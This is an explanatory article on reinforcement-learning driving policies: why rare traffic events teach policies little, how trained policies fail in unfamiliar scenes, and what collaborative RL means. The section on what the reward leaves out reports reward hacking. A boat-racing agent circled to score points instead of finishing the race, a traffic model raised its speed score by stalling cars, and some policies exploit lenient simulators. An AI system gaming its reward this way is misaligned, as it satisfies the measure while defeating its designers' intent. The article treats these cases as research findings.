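# Learned Driving Policies in Rare Traffic Situations, and Collaborative Reinforcement Learning as a Response

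## Learned driving policies, rare situations and the meanings of "collaborative"

A driving policy is the function, usually a neural network, that turns what an automated car observes into a driving action. Engineers can write this function by hand, fit it to recordings of human drivers, or train it by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical score for their consequences and adjusts itself to score higher. A policy trained by reinforcement learning can drive well for a long time and then act senselessly in a situation that was rare in its training. "Collaborative reinforcement learning" is a loose name for several different methods that researchers have proposed to address such failures. In some of these methods the collaborators are the cars that need to become safer, and in others they are simulated traffic designed to make those cars crash.

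### A merge as a learning problem

Suppose a car on a ramp must join a highway before the ramp runs out, while a truck and two other cars occupy the lane it needs. Reinforcement learning divides this manoeuvre into short time steps, perhaps a tenth of a second each. The state *s* describes the scene at one step, including the car's speed, the length of ramp left, and the positions and speeds of the other vehicles. No sensor measures whether the truck driver means to give way, so in practice the car observes only part of the state. The action *a* is what the car does next, such as accelerating, braking or steering. The reward *r* is a number the designer assigns to the result. A designer might give 1 for a completed merge and subtract 0.1 for each hard brake and 100 for a collision.

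Reward at a single step is a poor guide, since braking now may be what makes a clean merge possible three seconds later. Training therefore aims at the return, the sum of future rewards with later rewards discounted:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a merge completed three steps from now adds 0.9³, or about 0.73, to the present return. The policy, written π(*a*|*s*), gives the probability of each action in each state, and the goal is to find the policy with the highest expected return. The value function *V*(*s*) is the expected return from a state if the car follows its policy from there on. It is high beside a wide gap and low beside a closed lane with twenty metres of ramp left. The action-value function *Q*(*s*,*a*) is the expected return if the car first takes action *a* and then follows the policy,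 so the car can use it to compare accelerating in front of the truck with dropping in behind it.

Q-learning estimates these action values from experience. Li, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving*, give the update as

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha \left[ r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) \right]$$

where *s'* is the next state and the learning rate α sets the size of the correction. The bracket holds the gap between a fresh estimate (the reward just received, plus the discounted value of the best next action) and the old one. Suppose the old estimate for accelerating is 0.5, the step brings no reward, and the best action in the next state has an estimate of 0.8. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1 the estimate rises from 0.5 to 0.522. Many thousands of such corrections carry the effect of a crash or a clean merge back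 to the earlier actions that led to it. A real ramp has far too many states for a table, so a neural network supplies the estimates, and the trained car takes the action with the highest one. It does so in every state, including states where the estimate rests on next to no experience.

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. Let θ stand for the weights of the policy network and *R* for the total reward of one whole attempt at the merge. The direction in which to change the weights is

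$$\nabla_\theta \, \mathbb{E}[R] = \mathbb{E}\left[ R \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) \right]$$

In practice, the computer runs many attempts. After each one, it adjusts the weights to make the actions taken more probable if the attempt was well rewarded and less probable if it was badly rewarded. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua pointed out in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2016) that the formula holds even when the future depends on more than the current state and action. That suits a merge, where the truck driver's next move may depend on something that happened five seconds ago. Much current work combines the two approaches, using one network, the actor, to output actions and another, the critic, to estimate how good they are.

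Usually only one car learns. Li and colleagues explain that the other vehicles, pedestrians and traffic lights are then part of its environment. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several road users have their own policies and rewards, and those rewards may coincide, conflict or be a mix of the two. However, the number of joint states and actions grows rapidly with each added agent.

### Learning from reward and learning from human drivers

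The main alternative is imitation learning, in which a network is trained on recorded states to output the action a human driver took in each. Nobody has to write a reward, and no car has to crash for the network to learn to avoid crashing. However, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues observed that different drivers, and even the same driver at different times, act differently in the same state, so a network often cannot match them closely, and its small errors may then accumulate into large ones. A car that starts each merge slightly later than the drivers it imitates soon has less ramp left than they ever had, and the recordings offer little guidance there. A decade later, two of the same researchers, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), noted in *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* that a driver may have several safe choices at a given moment, while the recording contains only the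 one the driver made.

Human skill also limits how well a policy trained by imitation can drive. PlusAI's *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which describes how the company trains self-driving trucks, points out that training on expert human driving tends to reproduce it, whereas the company wants its trucks to drive more safely than expert humans do.

Reinforcement learning can in principle surpass the human drivers it is modelled on, but it learns partly from failures, and developers cannot let a car learn by crashing on public roads. They therefore train it in simulation. Replaying recorded traffic there is inadequate because a recorded truck drives on even if the learning car brakes. *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), from the American robotaxi company Waymo, describes closed-loop simulation, in which the traffic reacts to the car, as essential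 for reinforcement learning. Offline reinforcement learning avoids the risk of crashes by using a fixed set of recordings, but it cannot try out anything that the recordings lack.

A policy trained only with simulated drivers may drive in ways that people find hard to interpret. This can happen in self-play, where the other road users are copies or earlier versions of the policy itself. *Self-play reinforcement learning with minimal human data produces human-compatible autonomous driving policies* (2026) addresses the problem by using only 30 minutes of human demonstrations to constrain the learning. Training took 15 hours on a single consumer graphics processor, and the resulting policies coordinated well with human drivers. Developers therefore seldom have to choose between imitation and reinforcement learning. In 2016, Shalev-Shwartz and his colleagues suggested that a policy could start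 from imitation and then improve by policy gradient.

### Reinforcement learning in cars on the road

Several companies now use reinforcement learning in their products, always in combination with other methods. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a loop of three models: a simulator supplies the traffic, a "Critic" grades the driving, and reinforcement learning trains the driving model on the resulting rewards and penalties. Waymo had earlier relied heavily on recordings of manual driving. In the car, a separate validation layer checks every trajectory from the learned model against physical limits and traffic law. By August 2026, Waymo's cars had driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver.

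Tesla's FSD (Supervised) runs mainly in customers' own cars and had 1.28 million active subscriptions at the end of March 2026. Tesla's *Q1 2026 Update* (2026) reports that version 14.3, launched in April, came with an upgraded reinforcement-learning stage of training, meant to improve how the system handles "long-tail" edge cases. The release notes for version 14.3.7, reproduced in Tessie's *Version 2026.21.5* (2026), list an upgrade to the same stage in August. Tesla's *Article 39*, a dossier in support of European approval, describes the core of the system as a neural network that learns to imitate good human driving, so reinforcement learning appears to refine a policy based on imitation. The dossier also classes the system as Level 2 automation, in which the driver must watch the road and intervene when necessary, though some of Tesla's robotaxis in Texas run without that supervision.

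Momenta, a Chinese supplier of driving software, has moved quickly in the same direction. In April 2025 the Shanghai government's *Six major carmakers signed up to Momenta technology* (2025) reported that Momenta's chief executive credited the company's success with carmakers partly to imitation learning, and that R6, a model based on reinforcement learning, would follow later that year. In August, Momenta (2025) announced that R6 would debut in the Buick Electra L7. According to Momenta (2026), R6 learns from rewards as well as from more than 100 million samples of recorded driving, which engineers selected from 8 billion kilometres. Its successor, R7, went into mass production in April 2026 and does its reinforcement learning inside a world model, a network that predicts how a scene will develop. Momenta (2026) reports that more than 800,000 cars carry one of its systems, but that total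 includes cars running older models.

Other companies were nearer to launch than to mass use when they described their methods. Mobileye's *Prof. Amnon Shashua at CES 2026* (2026) presents a driving policy learned through self-play on real road layouts, with safety-critical control under formal safety layers. The company then planned its first American robotaxi deployments for later that year. In *Mobileye Develops a "Social Intelligence" Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Schwiger (2026) reports that Shashua, Mobileye's chief executive, told investors the method rests on multi-agent reinforcement learning. PlusAI's truck planner generates several candidate trajectories, and a layer named Guardrails screens them for collisions before the truck commits to one. Pairing a learned driver with a conventional check is also common outside reinforcement learning. In the Mercedes-Benz CLA, for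 instance, NVIDIA runs a classical safety system in parallel with its learned driving software.

All of this comes from the companies themselves, and none of them measures the contribution of reinforcement learning separately. Waymo reports a more than tenfold reduction in serious-injury crashes relative to human drivers, but that figure is for the whole system of sensors, maps, learned models and checks.

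### Three meanings of "rare"

Rare situations are a large part of these companies' case for reinforcement learning. But "rare" can mean three things, and a policy that handles situations that are rare in one sense may fail in situations that are rare in another.

"Rare" may mean infrequent in traffic. *Driving The Long Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) gives the example of a motorcyclist who has fallen and lies in the road, facing oncoming traffic. Any one such scene is very unlikely, but there are so many kinds that together they dominate the safety risk. How often a company meets them depends on how much it drives. Waymo writes of "one in a million" events that its cars handle every week. If the phrase means once in a million miles, a fleet that drives several million miles a week should expect several such events a week.

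A situation that is common on the road can still be missing from the training data. The training distribution consists of the situations that a policy encounters in training and how often it encounters them. A situation is out-of-distribution if it appears there rarely or never. A merge in falling snow is ordinary in Oslo in January, but out-of-distribution for a policy trained only on dry Californian roads. Training can also deliberately make a rare event common. PlusAI gives the example of commanding 60% of the simulated drivers to attempt a lane change at the same moment, which hardly ever happens on a highway. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua concede that even their very large collection of recordings has gaps, and they fill some of them with generated video. For a burning vehicle beside an open lane, Waymo relies on a model with general knowledge of images and language, which can prompt the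 car to turn round even though the way ahead is physically clear.

Finally, a situation can be new even when every element in it is familiar. PlusAI describes a driver on the ramp who hesitates and then darts forward, a driver in the next lane who drifts sideways while texting, and a car in front that brakes hard for something out of sight. Each is a common nuisance, and the danger lies in meeting all of them at once. If ten features describe a merge and each can take five values, there are 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, possible merges. A training set can contain every value thousands of times and still miss most of these merges. The policy may handle them anyway, if what it learned about each element carries over to the combination. Whether it does has to be tested on the combinations themselves, because it can't be inferred from how often each element occurs.

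### Where the phrase comes from, and what it covers

Ayvaz, Cheng and Hao (2023) attempted roughly this in *Potential-based Credit Assignment for Cooperative RL-based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*. They wrote that automated vehicles may perform remarkably well in generic cases, but that their "irrational action in some unforeseen cases" raises critical safety concerns. "Unforeseen" could cover any of the three kinds of rarity. "Irrational" has a narrower meaning in their experiments than in ordinary speech, because the reward is for a frontal collision by the car under test. They proposed collaborative reinforcement learning (the title uses "cooperative" to mean the same thing), in which simulated vehicles learn to cause such collisions together, and a method for working out how much each vehicle contributed.

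The car under test is the target of this collaboration and learns nothing from it. A better result in the paper means more crashes, and roads become safer only if engineers then use the crashes to repair the policy. Elsewhere the collaborators are the learning drivers themselves, or cars already on the road, so a good result has to be read differently in each of the four uses of the term:

- In testing, the simulated truck and cars around the ramp, all under the tester's control, share a reward for making the driving policy under test fail.
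- In training, many drivers learn at once in the same simulated traffic, often by self-play, as did the policy of Cusumano-Towner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, which averaged 17.5 years of continuous simulated driving between incidents.
- Across a fleet, cars pool their experience, either as raw data or, in federated learning, as model updates that a server combines into one model.
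- At the moment of action, a safety layer inside the car, or an exchange of plans with the cars around it, checks a proposed manoeuvre and replaces it if it breaks a stated rule.

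## Why rare events teach a policy so little

Training adjusts a policy's weights in small steps, each based on an average over a batch of samples. A sample may be one simulated attempt at a merge or one moment of recorded driving. If nearly all the samples in a batch are uneventful, the average contains very little information about crashes. Liu and Feng (2024) named this problem the "curse of rarity" and described it mathematically in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*. They attribute it to the extreme rarity of dangerous events combined with the great many variables needed to describe them, from the weather to the habits of other drivers. The industry usually speaks of a "long-tail challenge", but they consider the shape of the distribution irrelevant.

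### What a batch contains

Let *X* be a sample and *f*(*X*) the quantity that training tries to raise, such as the return. The ideal change to the weights θ is the gradient of the average of *f* over every situation the policy could meet in training. Nobody can compute that average, so the computer estimates the gradient from a batch of *n* samples:

$$\tilde{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} Y_i$$

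Here *Y*ᵢ is the gradient that sample *i* contributes, which is the bracketed term in the policy-gradient formula for the merge, computed for one attempt. The estimate is correct on average, but its error in any one batch depends on its variance.

If one sample in a million is safety-critical, a batch of 10,000 contains at least one critical sample about 1% of the time, since 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.01. The other 99% of batches change the policy without any information about crashes. When a batch does include a critical sample, that sample makes up one ten-thousandth of the average.

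The ordinary samples do harm because they add noise. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua trace this noise to moments when a driver has several safe choices. Suppose that half of all drivers pass a parked van before an oncoming car arrives and half wait for it. A policy that gives each choice a probability of one half has nothing left to learn here, yet every recording pushes it towards the choice that driver made. The pushes cancel in the long run but not within a batch. Luck has a similar effect in reinforcement learning, because the return from the same merge depends on what the truck happens to do.

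### Theorem 1

To measure the damage, Liu and Feng compare the ordinary estimate with one that uses the same batch but sets the contribution of every ordinary sample to zero:

$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} Y_i \, \mathbb{I}_B(X_i)$$

The indicator 𝕀_B is 1 if the sample belongs to the set *B* of safety-critical events and 0 if it belongs to the set *A* of ordinary ones. The probability of *B* is 10⁻ʳ, and the exponent *r* is its rarity. The theorem needs two conditions:

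- Zero average: the gradients of ordinary samples cancel out, so that 𝔼[*Y* 𝕀_A] = 0.
- Equal size: for each weight *k*, squared gradients are on average as large in critical samples as in all samples, so that 𝔼[*Y*ₖ² 𝕀_B] = 10⁻ʳ 𝔼[*Y*ₖ²].

If the zero-average condition holds, both estimates are correct on average, and the critical-only estimate never has the larger variance. If the equal-size condition holds as well, the variance of the ordinary estimate is at least 10ʳ times that of the critical-only one. Liu and Feng prove this in a few lines. For a single sample,

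$$\begin{aligned}
\mathrm{Var}(Y_k \mathbb{I}_B) &= \mathbb{E}[Y_k^2 \mathbb{I}_B] - (\mathbb{E}[Y_k])^2 \\
&= 10^{-r}\,\mathbb{E}[Y_k^2] - (\mathbb{E}[Y_k])^2 \\
&\le 10^{-r}\left(\mathbb{E}[Y_k^2] - (\mathbb{E}[Y_k])^2\right) = 10^{-r}\,\mathrm{Var}(Y_k)
\end{aligned}$$

The first line uses the zero-average condition, which makes the mean of *Y*ₖ𝕀_B equal to the mean of *Y*ₖ. The second line uses the equal-size condition. The inequality holds because 10⁻ʳ is at most 1, so the last line subtracts less than the one above it. Averaging over a batch divides both variances by *n*, so their ratio stays the same.

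Liu and Feng describe the variance as growing exponentially with rarity, but their measure of rarity, *r*, is a logarithm, so the ratio grows tenfold when critical events become ten times rarer. If one sample in a million is critical, and critical samples mostly push the weights in the same direction, the ordinary estimate needs on the order of 10¹² samples before the signal is as large as the noise. The critical-only estimate needs about 10⁶. It cannot do better, because discarding ordinary samples removes noise without adding critical samples. In 99 batches out of 100, the critical-only estimate is zero because the batch contains no critical samples.

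Both conditions hold only roughly in practice. Liu and Feng illustrate the zero-average condition with test traffic that is learning to cause crashes, for which uneventful driving contains almost no useful information. The condition fits a driving policy less well, because early in training the policy learns from ordinary samples to stay in its lane and make progress, and it could not drive at all without them. The condition becomes more realistic once the policy has mastered routine driving. According to Liu and Feng, the ordinary average need not be exactly zero, only near zero and far smaller than the critical one.

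The equal-size condition is most plausible at the start of training, when the weights are random. It tends to fail later, which narrows the gap between the two estimates. In the merge described earlier, the reward was −100 for a collision and 1 for a completed merge, so the gradient from a crash might be 100 times as large as an ordinary one, and its square 10,000 times as large. If every critical sample were a crash, the ratio of the variances would then be about 100 instead of a million.

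Deciding which samples are critical is also hard. Liu and Feng (2022), in the preprint of the same paper, warn that crashes alone are not enough, because the policy also needs near misses to learn which actions prevented a crash. Yet much of a recording that ends in a crash may be uncritical, since the danger often begins only when another driver does something unexpected.

### Why a safer policy has less to learn from

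In reinforcement learning, the policy generates its own samples, so as it becomes safer, it produces fewer of the critical attempts it needs to improve further. Suppose that early in training one attempt in 10,000 is critical. A batch of 10,000 attempts then has a 63% chance of containing at least one critical attempt. Once the policy is a hundred times safer, that chance falls to 1%. As an extreme case, Liu and Feng estimate in a preprint that cars as safe as human drivers would have one fatal crash about every 100 million miles.

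*World Engine* (2026), which trains driving models on reconstructed dangerous scenes, offers some evidence of this from a commercial system. Its researchers looked for recorded scenes in which a model's planned path would hit something or leave the road. These made up a much smaller share of the scenes for Huawei's model, trained on more than 80,000 hours of driving, than for a small academic model. Training Huawei's model on them still reduced the number of simulated collisions, so a strong policy has less to learn from but can still improve.

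Recordings of human driving have a similar gap. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) points out that drivers and safety operators resolve most conflicts before they escalate, so almost all the recorded encounters ended safely. A network that learns how traffic behaves from these recordings has very few examples of what happens when nobody brakes in time.

### Why a larger penalty does not solve the problem

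If crashes are too rare to affect the average return, the designer could penalise each one more heavily. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues examined this idea in 2016, using a manoeuvre that earns a return between −1 and 1 if it ends without an accident and −*r* if it ends in one, where *r* is now the size of the penalty. If accidents have probability *p*, they contribute only −*pr* to the average return.

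With a penalty of 100 and one accident in a million attempts, the average loss is 0.0001 per attempt. A more aggressive policy that crashes ten times as often loses a further 0.0009. But if it also completes one more merge in every thousand attempts, at a reward of 1 each, it gains 0.001 and comes out ahead. Training would then favour the more dangerous policy, because its average reward is higher. To rule this out, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue, the accident penalty *r* must be much larger than 1/*p*, where *p* is the probability of an accident.

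The price is variance. They show that

$$\mathrm{Var}[R] \ge pr^2 - (pr + 1 - p)^2 \approx pr^2$$

If the probability of an accident per attempt is *p* = 10⁻⁶ and the penalty is *r* = 10⁶, which only just reaches 1/*p*, accidents lower the average return by 1, as much as failing to complete every merge. But the variance is about a million and the standard deviation about 1,000, whereas without accidents neither could exceed 1. This noise slows the learning of everything else. Estimating an average return to within about 0.1, a difference that might separate a smooth style of merging from a clumsy one, takes around 100 attempts if the standard deviation is 1 and around 100 million if it is 1,000.

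A common way to reduce variance is to subtract a baseline, an estimate of the typical return, before computing the gradient. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues doubt that this would be enough, because the rare, enormous penalties would also make the baseline hard to estimate. However the reward is adjusted, a policy that has an accident with probability *p* on each attempt must also make 1/*p* attempts on average before it has one to learn from. For their example of *p* = 10⁻⁹, that is a billion attempts at overtaking.

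The limit applies only if dangerous situations are as rare in training as in natural traffic. A simulator can start an episode with the truck already drifting into the lane, or reward the policy for keeping its distance long before a collision. The argument is therefore strong against training in natural traffic with a large penalty, but weaker against reinforcement learning in general. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues drew the broader conclusion that safety should come from hard constraints outside the learned part of the system.

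### Why more ordinary driving helps little

Companies can also simply collect more data. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua estimated how far this would go, using a small artificial network that learns from examples with a known distribution. If one type of example has probability *p*, then after *T* training steps its useful contribution has grown to about *pT*. The noise from common examples grows like a random walk, to about √(*T*/*d*), where *d* is the number of dimensions of the input. The ratio of signal to noise is

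$$\frac{pT}{\sqrt{T/d}} = p\sqrt{Td}$$

so the network needs at least about 1/(*dp*²) steps to learn the rare type. With *p* = 10⁻⁶ and *d* = 1,000, that is a billion. More data of the same mix does help, but four times as much only doubles the ratio. The model is far simpler than a real driving network, and its authors run a company that sells an alternative to learning everything from recordings. Its main prediction, slow progress on rare cases, can however be compared with experiments on real driving data.

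Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trained models on between 10,000 and 4 million recorded demonstrations. The average distance between the planned path and the human driver's path shrank by about 12% with each doubling of the data. When the models drove in simulation, their safety scores rose quickly at first, but the gains slowed between 200,000 and 700,000 demonstrations.

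The researchers then kept the total amount of data fixed and doubled the number of demonstrations of two scenario types that the model handled badly. Errors in those scenarios fell by 9.7% to 16.9%, and quadrupling the number cut them by 22.8% to 32.9%. In those scenarios, a few hundred or a few thousand well-chosen recordings helped about as much as doubling the entire dataset helped on average. Error here means distance from a human driver's path, so the results show how to learn scenarios that are rare in the data, but not necessarily how to prevent crashes.

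*World Engine* comes closer to measuring danger. Its tests use four-second reconstructions of recorded scenes in which existing models were likely to fail, and a model succeeds if it neither collides nor leaves the road. The starting model succeeded in 73.7% of them. Further training on common driving improved its planning in common scenes but lowered its success rate in the rare ones to 69.6%. Training in simulated variations of rare scenes raised it to 88.9%. The researchers estimate that matching this improvement with ordinary data would take about ten times as much of it, but they extrapolated well beyond their largest dataset to get that figure.

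The best evidence that more data helps comes from Waymo. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained models by imitation on 447,000 hours of driving and found that failures in simulation kept falling as they increased computing power, model size and data together. They had filtered the recordings for interesting and diverse scenes, so the added data was not just more ordinary driving. They also counted a model as failing if it made much more or much less progress than the human driver, so the total is a poor measure of crashes alone. In a smaller simulated study, *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026), the performance of imitation learning levelled off after about 20,000 scenes. More data keeps improving average driving for a long time, but there is little sign that it is an efficient way to learn the rare cases.

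### Three families of remedy

In their preprint, Liu and Feng sort the possible remedies into three groups: training on the set of critical events *B*, reasoning from the set of ordinary events *A*, and making *B* smaller.

Training on critical data requires finding or creating it. Tech Brew (2026) reports that Motional, an American robotaxi company, built a data-mining system after concluding that less than 1% of its fleet's driving data was helpful. *Mining the Long Tail* (Guillen-Perez, 2025) compares ways of choosing such data for offline reinforcement learning, where sampling all recordings equally produces brittle policies. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) discarded 99.3% of time steps as uncritical, which let them train test traffic that ordinary reinforcement learning could not. Selection cannot supply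 a kind of event that nobody has recorded, which is one reason to have simulated traffic create dangerous situations. Pooling data across a fleet increases the number of critical samples but not their share, so either the cars still have to select what they send or the server has to select what it uses.

A policy that could reason from ordinary events would need less critical data. Liu and Feng note that people learn to drive in under a hundred hours, and they suggest that models trained on language and images might supply some of the general knowledge that people bring. This approach amounts to rejecting the zero-average condition in Theorem 1, because it assumes that ordinary experience can teach a policy something about crashes. Kannan (2026) argues for it on behalf of Motional in *Cracking the Long-Tail Code in Autonomous Driving with nuReasoning*. In the dataset, *nuReasoning* (2026),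 a clip counts as valuable only if something unusual in it clearly changes how the car drives, so a strange object that the car can ignore does not qualify. Zheng and colleagues found that, with enough data, their models could combine familiar elements to handle new scenes. Liu and Feng caution that language models still make things up, which is a serious fault in a system that must decide whether the road ahead is clear.

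Making critical events rarer reduces harm even if the policy learns nothing. A rule-based check can force a car to keep a longer distance, and roadside sensors or messages from other cars can reveal a vehicle hidden behind a truck. But the extra information takes time to gather and combine, and Liu and Feng report that many existing methods may make decisions worse in the dangerous situations they are meant for. When these methods do make critical events rarer, the policy also has even fewer chances to learn how to handle them.

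## How a trained policy fails in a situation it has not met

Standard methods give a driving policy no way to decline to act in an unfamiliar state. When its action looks senseless, people may call the policy irrational, but that word can refer to a mistake in the policy, a mistake in its reward, or behaviour that is not a mistake.

### What "irrational" can mean

A policy may choose an action that scores badly under the reward it was trained on. With the merge rewards used earlier (1 for completing the merge, −0.1 for each hard brake, −100 for a collision), accelerating into the side of the truck is a failure of this kind, and better training could in principle correct it.

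A policy may also choose a bad action because a badly written reward scores it highly. Suppose the car cuts in a metre ahead of the truck, and the truck driver has to brake hard. The car earns 1, because the reward counts only the car's own braking. It would have earned 0.9 if it had braked once and dropped in behind the truck. More training would only make the car cut in more reliably, so the designer has to change the reward.

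Other actions merely look odd to people. *Robust Learning for Autonomous Agents in Stochastic Environments* (Lecerf, 2022) gives the example of a car that creeps into an intersection to find out whether the other drivers will let it through. The car is collecting information that it cannot get by waiting, though a passenger might think it is confused.

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) suggests a procedure that helps to tell a bad policy from a bad reward. An engineer takes a drive that contains undesirable behaviour, changes it just enough to remove that behaviour, and computes the return of both versions. If the original has the higher return, the reward probably encourages the behaviour. If the corrected version has the higher return, the policy missed an action that the reward favours. A reckless merge can go well by luck, so the comparison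 should average over many ways the traffic might respond.

### How an overestimated action wins

Suppose a policy with a value network was trained on dry roads and must now handle the merge on packed snow. Nothing in its training showed that snow matters, so the network gives each action the same value as on a dry road. But on snow, accelerating in front of the truck ends in a collision one time in five. Ignoring discounting, the true value of accelerating is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 100 = −19.2. Dropping in behind the truck is still safe but takes two hard brakes instead of one.

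| Action | Network's estimate | True value on snow | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate in front of the truck | 1.0 | −19.2 | +20.2 |
| Brake and drop in behind it | 0.9 | 0.8 | +0.1 |
| Stop at the end of the ramp | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0 |

The car accelerates because accelerating has the highest estimate, 1.0, even though the network's estimates for the other two actions are nearly right. Overestimating a dangerous action makes the car carry it out, which does more damage than underestimating a good action and taking the next best one.

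The highest of several value estimates tends to be too high, even when the errors are random. Suppose four actions are each worth 0.5, and each estimate is independently either 0.3 too high or 0.3 too low, with equal probability. The highest estimate is 0.8 unless all four are too low, so on average it is 15/16 × 0.8 + 1/16 × 0.2 ≈ 0.76. Q-learning uses the highest estimate to update the value of the previous state, so the overestimate spreads to earlier states. Double DQN, one of the methods that Li and colleagues survey, reduces this bias by choosing the action with one network and taking its value from another. If the two networks' errors are independent, the value in this example averages 0.5. On snow, though, two networks trained only on dry roads are likely to make the same mistake.

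Reinforcement learning in a simulator corrects many overestimates of an action's value, because the car tries the action and crashes, which lowers the estimate. It can only correct overestimates about driving in snow if the simulator includes snow. Offline reinforcement learning, which trains on recorded driving, cannot make this correction because the policy never tries its own choices. Li and colleagues explain that the policy's value estimates become less accurate as it moves away from the recorded driving. Several offline methods therefore keep the policy close to the recorded actions, which also limits how far it can improve on them.

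The error can begin even earlier, in what the car perceives. *WZPlanner* (2026) measured this for a learned planner that steers through roadworks in simulation. The planner's F1 score for lane detection, which combines missed and false detections on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.97 in familiar towns to 0.50 in unfamiliar ones. When the network did find a lane, its average position error grew only from 8 to 20 centimetres, so the larger problem was missed lanes. This result does not depend on reinforcement learning, so it is evidence about learned driving networks in general.

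### Different situations that look the same

Sometimes the network estimates values correctly for its training and still chooses badly, because the car cannot see what distinguishes one situation from another. *Reinforcement Learning based Control of Imitative Policies for Near-Accident Driving* (Cao, Bıyık and colleagues, 2020) describes a car that wants to turn left across traffic while a truck blocks its view of an oncoming car. The scene looks the same to the policy whether or not the oncoming car is there, so it has to respond the same way in both cases.

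When a truck blocks the view of the road behind it, the policy's response depends on how often trucks hid a car in training. Suppose turning at once earns a reward of 1 if the road behind the truck is empty and −100 if it is not, while braking to wait earns 0.9. If *q* is the probability of a hidden car, the expected reward for turning at once is 1 − 101*q*. In training, one truck in 10,000 hid a car, so the expected reward for turning was about 0.99 and the policy learned to turn. On a busier road where one truck in 100 hides a car, it is −0.01. Braking is now the better action, but the policy still turns because it receives the same observation as in training.

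More training on the quiet road would not help. A policy with memory might, because it could recall a car that went out of sight behind the truck two seconds ago. The car could also edge forward until the view opens. Lecerf distinguishes randomness, such as a dice throw, from lack of knowledge, which a car can reduce by exploring. In traffic, the boundary is partly the designer's choice, because another driver's intention can be modelled as random or as a hidden fact that the car can try to discover.

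### What the reward leaves out

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a well-known example of a badly written reward. A program learned to play a boat-racing game that awarded points for hitting targets along the course. It found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets as they reappeared. The boat caught fire, rammed other boats and never finished the race, but the program scored on average 20% more than human players.

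Knox and colleagues looked for comparable faults in 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving. For nine of them, they could estimate the returns of a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway to its destination and of a car that stays safely parked. Under seven of the nine reward functions, the drive that ended in a crash had the higher return.

Knox and colleagues also calculated the crash rate at which each reward gives driving and staying parked equal value. By the same calculation, if staying on the ramp is worth 0, attempting the merge is worth more whenever the chance of a crash is below 1 in 101, which is far too lenient for a manoeuvre that commuters make every day. None of the nine published rewards required a policy to drive more safely than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American. Under the strictest, a policy that crashed about 2,000 times as often as that would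 still have scored at least as well as one that stayed parked. The rewards came from research projects from 2021 or earlier, including one set in a racing game, so they don't show what companies use now. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that a heavy collision penalty can teach a policy early in training not to move at all. They suggest starting with a light penalty and raising it to its true weight as the driving improves.

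In at least 13 of the 19 publications, the reward also included hints about how to drive, such as staying near the centre of the lane or not changing lanes. Such hints speed up learning and do little harm in ordinary traffic, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Training seldom includes cases like this, where the hint is wrong. Designers are unlikely to notice the problem because they tend to adjust rewards by trial and error. All eight research groups that described their process to Knox and colleagues had changed the reward until the learned driving satisfied them. This removes faults in the cases they watched, but they don't know how the changes affect driving in other situations.

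More recent work shows that even a small gap in scoring can let a model score well while driving badly. *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a standard score that compares a planned path with human-rated paths, but only at three and five seconds ahead. A path could score well at both points and still wander between them, so the researchers added checkpoints at one, two and four seconds for training. In *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026), an early version of a traffic model raised its score for speed mainly by making the simulated cars stall. Checks on how far the cars moved revealed the problem.

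*AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes policies that exploit a flawed reward from those that exploit a training environment that allows things it should not. For instance, if every simulated truck brakes in time, a policy can learn to cut in front of trucks even though its reward penalises collisions heavily. The designer then has to fix how the simulated trucks behave, because changing the reward would achieve little.

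### Sharp changes near an accident

When a car is close to an accident, a small difference in the scene can change which action is right. Suppose a left turn takes three seconds and an oncoming car is 40 metres away. At 12 metres per second, the oncoming car arrives after 3.3 seconds, just after the turning car has cleared its path. At 14 metres per second, it arrives after 2.9 seconds and hits the turning car. The policy should therefore turn in the first case and wait in the second, although the oncoming car's speed differs by only 2 metres per second.

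Cao and colleagues call such reversals phase transitions and argue that learned policies represent them badly. A neural network trained in the usual way tends to give similar outputs for similar inputs, which is why it can generalise. Near the boundary where the correct action changes from "accelerate" to "stop", it may blend the two into "roll forward slowly", which leaves the car standing across the oncoming lane. Experience on one side of the boundary can also mislead the policy on the other. The policy needs many samples close to the boundary to learn it accurately, but these are scarce, as the previous section described.

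Their remedy, in 2020, was to train two networks, one to imitate aggressive drivers and the other to imitate timid ones. Each style was consistent, with few sudden changes, so a small number of demonstrations was enough. A higher-level policy, trained by reinforcement learning, chose every few time steps which network should drive. Because it could only pick one style or the other, it could not output a dangerous compromise between them. In two driving simulators, this combination was safer and more efficient than either style alone, and people who compared the resulting drives preferred it. The higher-level policy still had to learn when to switch between the styles, and an unfamiliar scene could mislead it too.

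### How a car can notice that it is out of its depth

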